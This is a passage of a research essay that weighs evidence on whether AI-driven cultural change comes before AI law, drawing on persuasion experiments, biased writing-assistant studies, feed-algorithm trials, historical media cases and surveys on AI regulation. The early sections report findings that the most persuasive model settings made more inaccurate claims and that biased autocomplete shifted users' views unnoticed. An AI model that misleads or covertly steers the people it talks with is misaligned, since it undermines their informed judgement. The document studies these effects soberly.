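The other half of the premise, that the changed culture serves people less well, depends partly on how accurate the models are. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims that models made in conversations and found that the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive settings, compared with an average of 16%. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

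False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but its arguments no more convincing. David Rand, an author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce dozens of supporting claims runs out of good ones.

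In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This gives some support to the idea that AI persuasion can leave people worse informed without their noticing. But the models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

AI can also change beliefs for the better. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants who defended their own opinion against an AI partner softened their position and came to see people on the other side more favourably. An experiment that finds that AI changes beliefs therefore supports only the first half of the premise, unless it also shows that the new beliefs are worse for the people who hold them.

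### Help with writing

A writing assistant's influence is less visible than that of a chatbot arguing a case. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer leaned towards that answer, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

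*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in one experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of the tests, and others read the AI's arguments as a list before they started. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the group that wrote alone. That is close to an eighth of the scale's range, proportionally about as large as the effect of a persuasive conversation. The list had a weaker effect.

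Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. Merely seeing the suggestions may be enough, although these users chose to ignore them and could differ from other participants in ways that affect the result. The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views also moved towards the assistant's position.

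Warning people about the bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. In contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an opponent's argument more easily than a sentence they have already included in their own essay.

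*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a further explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would consider. For example, a student might know three arguments for school tests and three against. If the assistant brings up only those in favour, she can agree with every sentence and still finish with a one-sided essay. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the study was not designed to establish causes.

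Around three-quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments therefore show that biased suggestions can influence people who don't notice the bias. The researchers built in the bias, so the experiments do not show how biased ordinary writing assistants are. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

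### Words that pass into speech

Studies of language come closer to observing culture, because they look at what large numbers of people do without a researcher's prompting. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both the papers' abstracts and the talks, though some speakers may have been reading from notes that a chatbot helped write.

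*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses a much larger dataset of over a million hours of recorded speech. It treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, comparing speech before and after, and reports that people afterwards made more spontaneous use of words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often. But the release did not divide speakers into users and non-users, so someone who picked up a word may have got it from ChatGPT or from a colleague who uses ChatGPT. The second possibility is more interesting because ChatGPT would then have influenced someone who had never used it.

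This is the best evidence of spread, but it concerns only vocabulary. A lecturer can start saying "significant" twice as often without changing any of her beliefs. The result shows that machines can influence everyday habits, but not whether they also influence values.

### Feeds and elections

Recommendation algorithms choose what people see rather than writing it. Sahoo claims that these algorithms have already shifted election results. Two large field experiments seem at first to disagree about whether they affect politics at all.

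During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. This changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation, according to results published in 2023.

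*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switches in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, and found that only switching to the algorithmic feed changed users' political views. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had previously used the chronological feed. Those in this group who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.

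Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users follow while the algorithm is on. The algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists, some users start following those activists, and they keep seeing the posts after the algorithm is turned off. People who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, can find no effect even when the algorithm changed people's views years earlier.

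Other differences could also explain the conflicting results. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may react to an algorithm more strongly than people who never changed the settings. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The platforms also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, but Facebook's may not have done so in 2020.

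Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Even on X, switching the algorithm on did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one. A University of St.Gallen summary of the research suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that using a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds did change hostility between parties. That intervention targeted hostile posts directly, whereas turning on a whole algorithm also brings in more entertainment and many other changes.

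None of this establishes that an algorithm has shifted an election. The strongest result concerns opinions, on one platform, among people who had previously avoided its algorithm. In another experiment, people who deactivated their accounts during the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold set in advance, and giving up a platform is a bigger change than giving up its algorithm. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that TikTok recommended political content unevenly to Republican and Democratic accounts, but the accounts were automated, so the study could not measure any effect on voters.

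The experiments do not rule out such an effect either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed reaches 20% of voters and persuades one in a hundred of them to change sides. That would move 0.2% of all votes and change the margin by 0.4 points, enough to decide a very close election. The X estimates for people who switched the algorithm on had a margin of error of about four points, so the experiment would not have detected an effect of that size.

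Experiments that assign individuals to different social media feeds also miss effects that reach everyone. If politicians write angrier speeches because angry posts do well, users in both groups hear the speeches, so comparing the groups doesn't measure their effect.

### Which effects count as cultural

| Study | What the AI did | Did the effect last? | Did it reach people who had not used the AI? | Did it touch values? |
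|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Argued about policies | Yes, but only 1.9 of 12.9 points after 5 to 10 months | Not measured | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Argued for candidates | About a third after a month | Not measured | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested biased sentences | Not measured | Not measured | No, single issues only |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chose posts on X | Measured only while people used the feed | Not measured | No change in party identity |
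| *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* | Debated with people | Over two sessions | Not measured | Partly, through empathy and views of opponents |
| *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* | Supplied vocabulary | Unclear, since people kept using ChatGPT | Possibly | No |

No study in the table meets all three conditions, and most were not designed to. The largest gap is evidence on whether changes of opinion spread to other people. The survey workers who acted as human persuaders in the 2026 experiments offer a rough guide to how far such changes might spread by argument alone. Suppose an AI moves Ann's opinion by 13 points and she then makes the case to her neighbour. If she is as persuasive as the survey workers, his opinion would move by about 5 points, and most of that change would fade within months. This suggests that opinion changes caused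 by AI would not spread far by themselves.

The estimate could be too low, because the survey workers argued with strangers, while Ann's neighbour may trust her. People also pick up views without any argument, from what those around them seem to believe, and AI may change what others seem to believe. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that readers perceived writers and their opinions differently when they read AI-assisted text, which the writers had edited and approved, than when they read the writers' own words. A reader who never uses AI could therefore get a mistaken idea of what other people think.

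*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* comes closest to showing a change in values. Some participants had to argue against their own opinion, and their general tendency to empathise rose noticeably between the two sessions. If that change is real and lasts, it goes deeper than a change of opinion on one policy, though it is hardly the kind of change that worries Sahoo. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied values more directly by labelling those expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X. They found that the feed can favour values other than the ones users say they hold. This finding concerns what people see, which may not change the values they hold.

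### Whether rival AI systems cancel out

Even if AI persuasion has lasting effects, they might cancel out across a society. In the election experiments, models moved people towards whichever candidate they favoured, Harris or Trump. If both campaigns had equally good models and reached equal numbers of voters, average support would stay about the same. Smaller organisations may also be able to compete. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave a small open-source model a filter that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

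However, the two sides' persuasion can cancel out only if both have access to the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. False claims from the two sides also add up. A voter who hears ten from each side may keep her original opinion, but she now has twenty false claims to sort out.

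A more basic reply is that all the models may lean the same way. Let model i push its users by L + eᵢ, where L is the push that every model shares and eᵢ is its own. With n equally popular models, the average push is

L + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

If the models' individual pushes point in different directions, the second term shrinks as more models compete, but L stays the same. The Harris and Trump models, for example, pushed users toward different candidates, but both made it seem normal to discuss a vote with a chatbot.

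This shared push is closer to what Sahoo has in mind than the persuasion experiments are, because researchers in those experiments chose every position the AI argued for. A lean that nobody asked for would be better evidence for his view, and there are signs of one. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises research in which writing with AI drew people towards Western norms. Indian authors, for instance, described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Vargiu and Nai report that, across countries and models, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones.

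These findings concern what people write with AI and what AI writes, and do not show that Indian authors came to value their festivals less or that voters in general shifted in any direction. To measure the effect of a shared lean on values, researchers would have to give ordinary assistants to some communities and none to others, and follow both for years. Comparing one chatbot with another would not detect the effect, because L is the same for both.

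## Which came first in earlier cases, cultural change or law

Long before AI, scholars argued over whether ideas or material conditions change first. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Karl Marx held that the way people produce what they need shapes their law, politics and beliefs. On this view, people in a feudal economy believe in inherited rank because lords own the land, and the belief weakens when factories make land less important. A Marxist would expect AI to change work and ownership first, and beliefs about AI to follow.

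In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Max Weber argued that habits encouraged by Calvinism helped modern capitalism develop, though he did not claim that religion was the only cause. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save, and many looked for signs of their own salvation in disciplined, successful work. They also distrusted luxury, so they tended to reinvest their profits. Weber thought that capitalism no longer needed religion once it was established, because a merchant who relaxed would lose business to one who did not, whatever either believed. If he was right, culture can start a process that competition then keeps going, and a later change in culture may do little to stop it.

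Many economists now study how culture and institutions influence each other. Alesina and Giuliano reviewed the evidence in *Culture and Institutions* (2015) and treated the influence as mutual. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Culture, Institutions and Social Equilibria* (2021), describe culture as a stock of ideas that people can combine in different ways. For example, people can use the same religion to justify a monarchy in one century and a republic in the next, so a shift in political power may change which parts of a tradition they emphasise. If influence runs both ways, the main questions are how strong it is in each direction and how long it takes.

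### Television and votes

Television is a useful precedent because it reached some towns years before others, much as a researcher might give AI assistants to some communities but not others. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) studied Mediaset, the commercial network that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the early 1980s. Its channels showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and no news programmes until 1991. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, with a new party, Forza Italia. By then almost everyone in Italy could watch Mediaset, but some towns had received it for longer.

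Mediaset reached richer areas first, so a simple comparison of towns would be misleading. In a 2017 working paper, the source of the figures here, Durante and colleagues got around this by calculating how strong the signal was in each municipality in 1985 and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. Of two neighbouring towns at the same distance from a transmitter, one might get a poor picture because it lay behind a ridge, a difference that has little to do with politics. Once the researchers allowed for terrain and local conditions, signal strength was unrelated to how towns voted between 1976 and 1992.

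In 1994, an increase of one standard deviation in television signal strength raised Forza Italia's share of the vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between about 0.7 and 1.0 points in every national election up to 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by a former comedian, instead won about half a point more in towns with early reception. The two parties had different ideologies but similar populist language, which suggests that early viewers had become more open to a style of politics rather than loyal to Forza Italia's leader, Silvio Berlusconi.

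The effect is small, but so was the difference in exposure. By 1990, towns that Mediaset reached before 1985 had received its programmes for about seven years, and the others for about four. If every year of viewing counts equally, which is a strong assumption, Forza Italia's share of the vote in 1994 would have been about 1.5 percentage points lower without the entertainment television of the 1980s. Durante and colleagues estimate that, under the electoral system of the time, early viewing accounted for 18 of the 463 district seats that the two main coalitions contested.

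The effect was largest among the heaviest viewers, at close to 10 points for people who first had access to Mediaset before the age of ten, or at 55 or older. Those who had watched as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults, took less interest in politics and were less likely to join voluntary associations. Older viewers seem instead to have grown attached to the channels and gone on to watch their news, which favoured Berlusconi. Part of the effect among older people may therefore come from slanted news rather than entertainment.

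The Italian study provides better support than any of the AI experiments for the second premise of the culture-first argument, that changed culture changes politics. The effect lasted more than twenty years and involved habits as well as opinions. However, the sequence began with law. Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed only local broadcasting. Berlusconi got around the rule by having local stations show the same programmes at the same time, and in 1984 prosecutors demanded that his transmitters be switched off. The government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, lifted the restriction by emergency decree. Mediaset reached about half the population before the decree and 87% two years later.

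Politics later also helped protect the business. Berlusconi ran in 1994 partly because he feared a left-wing government would reform the media industry. The Italian case therefore resembles the loop Sahoo describes, but it began with a business plan and a politician's favour.

News channels have produced effects of a similar size. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, studied the conservative Fox News Channel, which started in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited channel space and added Fox News at different times, so neighbouring towns often differed in whether they had it by the 2000 election. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns with the channel than in towns without it. The towns that got Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived.

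Fox News also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, even though it gave most of those races no direct coverage, so viewers seem to have changed their general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush. The effect had not faded by 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, which was probably enough to decide that very close election. The share of non-Republican viewers it convinced to vote Republican is much less certain, ranging from 3% to 28% depending on who counts as a viewer. An earlier draft of their paper found no effect, so the result depends on the data and methods.

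Fox News is a weaker example of culture moving politics than Mediaset, because a channel with a political slant is already close to politics. Both studies compare whole towns, so their estimates include viewers' influence on their neighbours, unlike those from the feed experiments. They still leave out any effect that reached every town equally.

### Regimes, rulings and attitudes

The division of Germany allows a test of the opposite direction, whether people's preferences about the state depend on the state they have lived in. East Germans lived under a communist state for about four decades, while West Germans had a market economy, and in 1990 both came under the same system. To study this question, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, used a large survey that asked who should provide financial security for families and for people who were unemployed, ill,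 old or in need of care.

In a 2006 draft, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that in 1997, seven years after German reunification, people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar people from the West to want the state to take the main responsibility. They attribute about a quarter of this gap to economics, because the East had become poorer and benefited from public transfers. The rest seems to reflect a difference in beliefs. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out.

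The gap was larger for people who had spent longer under communism. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. The gap also shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002. About two thirds of that change came from individuals changing their minds, and one third from younger people replacing older ones. At that rate, the two halves of the country would agree within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

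That projection was too optimistic. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 on only one of the five. For instance, people from the East were still 9.8 points more likely to want the state to provide for the sick, a gap that had fallen by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. Young adults born after reunification to East German parents also favoured the state more than those with West German parents. This looks like a cultural belief that parents passed on to children who had never lived under the East German regime.

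The comparison between East and West Germany has two problems. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two regions already differed socially and economically before the Second World War. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left may have liked a strong state less than those who stayed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln point out that individuals changed their minds after 1990, so migration cannot be the whole explanation. It could still account for some of the gap that remained in 2017.

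The East German state also controlled schools, newspapers and most jobs, so the study does not show what an ordinary law can do. A closer test is Ofosu, Hehman and colleagues (2019), which compared anti-gay bias before and after US states legalised same-sex marriage. According to *Preference about Laws for the Legal Recognition of Same-Sex Relationships*, a paper about Taiwan that cites this study, legalisation sped up the decline of both openly stated bias and implicit bias (automatic negative associations).

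Attitudes were already changing before states legalised same-sex marriage, and the change sped up afterwards. The earlier change may have helped to bring about the laws, and McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S.* notes that attitudes and legislation may reinforce each other. Attitudes in the states that legalised early may also have been about to change faster anyway.

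The result was different in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in June 2015. Bias there rose immediately after the ruling, although Inverse reports that it had been falling before. Hehman suspected that it had since levelled off or declined, and said that the data could not explain the backlash. People who had not yet accepted the change may have felt threatened by a ruling from outside.

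In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Tankard and Paluck measured people's own opinions separately from their beliefs about what others think, which studies of attitudes often combine. They surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the same ruling. Personal opinions did not change, but estimates of how many others supported same-sex marriage rose sharply among both liberals and conservatives. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the researchers describe this rise as twice the size of the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years.

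They also ran an experiment before the ruling, in which more than 1,600 people read different versions of an article about how the court was likely to decide, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely perceived more public support for same-sex marriage and became more supportive of it themselves. So the claim that rulings change only perceived norms rests on the survey, which covered about five months. Private attitudes may take longer to change, which would explain why the survey found no shift in them while Ofosu and colleagues found a decline in bias.

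Perceived norms can matter even if private opinions never change. A man who privately disapproves of same-sex marriage may stop saying so at work once he thinks his colleagues support it, and a newcomer who hears no objections may assume nobody has any. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on same-sex couples' rights, lists four possible public responses to laws granting these rights: backlash, greater acceptance, polarisation and no change. Most of the evidence it covers points to greater acceptance.

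### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europe's dispute over genetically modified (GM) food is a closer parallel to AI governance because it concerned a new technology that companies wanted to sell and many people distrusted. The main events took place within about fifteen years.

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The European Community requires official consent before anyone releases GM organisms | Regulation |
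| February 1996 | British supermarkets start selling labelled GM tomato purée, which sells well | Adoption |
| March 1996 | The British government admits a probable link between "mad cow disease" (BSE) and a fatal human illness | Food scandal |
| Late 1996 | American soya that includes GM beans reaches European ports, and Greenpeace protests | Trade and campaigning |
| 1997 | The European Commission approves a GM maize against the wishes of most member governments, and Austria bans it | Regulation and politics |
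| 1998–99 | British supermarkets remove GM ingredients from their own products | Adoption falls |
| June 1999 | Five governments say they will block new approvals, which had stopped the previous autumn | Politics |
| 2003–04 | The European Union adopts stricter labelling and tracing rules, then resumes approvals | Regulation |

In one sense regulation came first, because the 1990 directive set special rules for GM organisms years before most Europeans had heard of them. It also gave member governments a say in each approval, which later let them block new ones. But the directive did not ban anything, so it cannot by itself explain why approvals stopped eight years later.

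The BSE scandal is a popular explanation. British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe, and people who had believed them had reason to doubt official assurances about GM food. The timing fits, since the EU's Eurobarometer surveys found less support for GM food in 1999 than in 1996 in most member countries. But the explanation matches the geography less well. Austria was among the first to resist, and more than a million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before the country found its first case of BSE. Shoppers in Britain, where the scandal was centred, kept buying the tomato purée for some time.

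Campaigners probably mattered more for the timing. The American soya arrived unlabelled, with GM and conventional beans mixed together, so shoppers could not avoid it as they could a labelled tin. This gave Greenpeace and other groups a complaint that people with no firm view on genetic modification could share. Supermarkets then had a commercial reason to act before the law required it, because promising GM-free food could win customers at little cost.

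Trade interests made it easier for European governments to restrict GM crops. Most of the crops came from North and South America, and few European farmers grew them. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. But protectionism does not explain why opinion changed, and large European companies were developing GM crops themselves.

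The most plausible order of events is therefore a cautious law, then a product, then campaigns that drew on existing distrust, then a halt to approvals. Public attitudes did influence politics, as the culture-first argument requires, but towards stricter rules. The case also shows that widespread unease may not affect policy until people have something specific to oppose, such as a shipment.

### The claim that decline came before AI

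Some critics of the gradual-disempowerment argument reject its starting assumption that today's systems serve people fairly well. In their view, American schools, news media and government had deteriorated before AI arrived, leaving people less able to notice or resist what AI does to them. If so, the process started with policy decisions that made people worse at thinking together, and AI-driven cultural change is a later stage.

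Their main example from the media is the Fairness Doctrine. From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, expected radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to present contrasting views. It abolished the doctrine in 1987, arguing that stations avoided controversy for fear of breaking the rule. Critics of the repeal say that it made partisan programmes cheaper and less risky. They say the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened limits on station ownership, then let large companies profit from these programmes. In this account, the change in law made media culture more divided, which in turn left the public less able to govern itself.

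Talk radio gives this account some support, because Rush Limbaugh's conservative programme went national in 1988, a year after the repeal. But music listeners had also been moving from AM to FM, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, and satellites had made national programmes cheap to distribute. Fox News is a poor example, because it started nine years after the repeal and reached its audience by cable and satellite, while the doctrine applied mainly to stations with broadcast licences. The channel might have developed in much the same way if the doctrine had survived.

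The main weakness of the claim is that the repeal took effect everywhere at once, so no group of American stations kept the Fairness Doctrine for a few more years and could serve as a comparison. In Italy, researchers could compare towns whose reception differed because of the hills. To support the claim, researchers would have to measure how one-sided programmes were before and after 1987, and compare licensed stations with media the doctrine never covered, such as newspapers. They would also have to show that audiences became less informed as a result, not only that programmes became more partisan. The Mediaset study is better evidence for the general idea than anything about the repeal, because it links looser media law to weaker literacy and civic engagement.

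Evidence of a wider decline is mixed. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Most of those years preceded the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause, but the rise also came thirty years after the repeal. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and concluded that ordinary citizens had little independent influence compared with economic elites and organised groups. Its data treat 1981 to 2002 as a single period, so they may show that government responded poorly to the public, but not that it had once responded well.

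The thesis could be right without the Fairness Doctrine, and it poses a problem for accounts that begin with AI. But poor reading skills and distrust of the news might make the public react more strongly to AI-made culture, or correct it more slowly, without having started the change.

### What carries over to AI

These cases give a rough idea of how large such effects are and how long they take. The figures are based on different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

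| Case | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediaset, in Durante and colleagues | Entertainment to votes | 0.85 points per standard deviation of signal | First visible in 1994, lasted until 2008 |
| Fox News, in DellaVigna and Kaplan | News to votes | 0.4 to 0.7 points | Within four years, no fading by 2004 |
| East Germany, in Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln | Regime to preferences | 14.5 to 17 points in 1997 | Built up over decades and still present in 2017 |
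| Marriage ruling, in Behavioral Scientist | Ruling to perceived norms | Twice the previous 15 years' rise in personal support | Immediate |
| GM food | Distrust to a halt in approvals | No new approvals for over five years | Two to three years after the first soya shipments |

The East German effect is far larger than the television effects, but this does not show that states generally have more influence than culture, because a few extra years of soap operas change a person's life far less than four decades under another political system. Exposure to AI could resemble either. A chatbot that someone consults twice a week is more like a television channel, whereas one that teaches children, screens job applicants and answers questions about politics would affect as much of life as the East German state did.

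The same half a point matters far more in an election as close as the one in 2000 than in a landslide. An average estimate of how much culture affects politics could therefore make the loop look weaker or stronger than it is at a decisive moment.

Culture seems to affect politics most when someone offers voters a way to act on a change that has already happened. Early Mediaset viewers voted like everyone else in 1987 and 1992, and their votes differed only when Berlusconi ran. Unease about GM food likewise had little effect until campaigners and supermarkets took it up. Law seems to affect culture most when it changes daily life for a long time, or when it comes from a body that people treat as a guide to what others think. It can provoke a backlash when it is well ahead of local opinion, as the marriage ruling did in 15 states.

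The delay matters most for policy. In Italy, nine years passed between the 1985 survey of transmitters and the first election that television visibly affected, and many of the people it affected most had been small children in 1985. If AI companions change how today's ten-year-olds think about politics, the change may not show in election results until the mid-2030s, and perhaps not even then unless a party gives them a reason to vote differently.

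## Public opinion, parties and incidents as causes of AI laws

The culture-first argument holds for AI only if changed attitudes affect politics and politics affects regulation, as happened in the dispute over GM food. Most of the evidence comes from American states, which have passed AI laws while Congress largely has not. It concerns opinion more than culture, because polling people about AI rules is far easier than tracking shared values. A weak link between opinion and law would therefore not rule out a slower cultural influence, for example through the kinds of people who stand for office.

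### Three models of how opinion reaches law

In the simplest model, called responsiveness, policy moves towards what the public wants. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw tested this in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018) by estimating how liberal each American state's public and policies were in each year from 1936 to 2014. States with more liberal publics went on to adopt more liberal policies, especially on social issues. Only a fraction of the effect came from one party replacing another, so officials already in office seem to have adapted to their voters. But policy changed slowly, and large shifts took many years. If AI policy works the same way, public opinion may hardly have begun to affect it.

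Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) adds that policy also affects opinion. People have an ideal level of policy, P*, and compare it with the level they have, P. What they ask for is the difference:

R = P* − P.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured from 0 to 10, the current level is 3, and the average voter wants 7. She asks for 4 more points. If the legislature raises the level to 5, she asks for only 2 more, although her ideal has not changed. Wlezien found this thermostatic response in American attitudes to spending on defence and social programmes.

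The formula helps interpret polls about AI. If fewer people ask for new AI rules next year, they may have become more relaxed about AI, which would lower P* and could be a cultural change, or they may have got some of the rules they wanted. A thermostatic public would slow the spiral that Sahoo describes, because looser rules would make people ask for stricter ones. This works only if people notice what the rules are, and few voters follow AI bills.

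Gilens and Page found that ordinary citizens have little independent influence, which supports a bleaker model in which economic elites and organised interests dominate. They compared what middle-income Americans, high-income Americans and interest groups wanted with what the government did over the next four years. They accept that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but think this is because richer people want the same ones.

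The main objection is that the rich and the middle class seldom disagree, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influence policy. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. This nearly even split does not address the influence of interest groups, and even a small advantage could matter if it fell on the most important questions.

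### What the public wants from AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on public opinion about AI. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, most strongly in China, the UK and the US.

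Lundgren and Tallberg studied what kind of AI regulation people wanted by asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or the international level. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but those differences were about a quarter as large.

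Respondents in every country leaned towards safety, though in China the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. Countries differed more on who should regulate AI. Brazilians slightly preferred that firms regulate themselves, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents wanted national rather than international rules, and Americans had no preference between the two.

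Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites with everyone else. They defined elites as people with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, so few of them are politicians. Elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, but they preferred governments to technology firms more strongly. Richer and better-educated people were also more likely to want AI regulated, so elites' weaker preference for safety does not mean they want firms left alone.

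This pattern makes it difficult to apply Gilens and Page's model to AI. If a government regulates AI, it does what both elites and ordinary citizens want, so nobody can tell which group influenced it. Elite and public influence would lead to different policies only where the groups disagree, such as on how much innovation to give up for safety. Even there, they differ only in degree, and Lundgren and Tallberg describe the comparison as exploratory.

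Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked at what such support depends on. They used telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. From the answers they built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables such as age, voting intention and fear of AI. The probability of each answer depends directly only on the variables whose arrows point to it:

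P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ),

where the "parents" of a variable are the ones with arrows leading to it. A computer searched for the diagram that best balanced accuracy against simplicity, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows kept appearing.

In the resulting network, support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and on their political alignment. Awareness of the rules depended mainly on how much people looked for information about AI. The adequacy question is close to Wlezien's R, since it asked whether the EU's rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. But the survey took only three days, so it cannot detect a thermostatic response, which is a change over time.

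Cremaschi and colleagues fixed the direction of some arrows in their network in advance, so those directions are not findings about cause. They allowed no arrow from views about AI to voting intention. The network could therefore show that politics affects views about AI, but not that those views affect how people vote, as the culture-first argument requires.

The German results also seem to conflict with those of Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that people's left-right position made no difference to whether they wanted regulation or which kind they preferred. The German survey asked which party people would vote for, rather than where they stand between left and right. An average over seven countries can also hide national differences. If the left is keener on AI rules in one country and the right is keener in another, the two effects can cancel out.

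### Similar preferences and different laws

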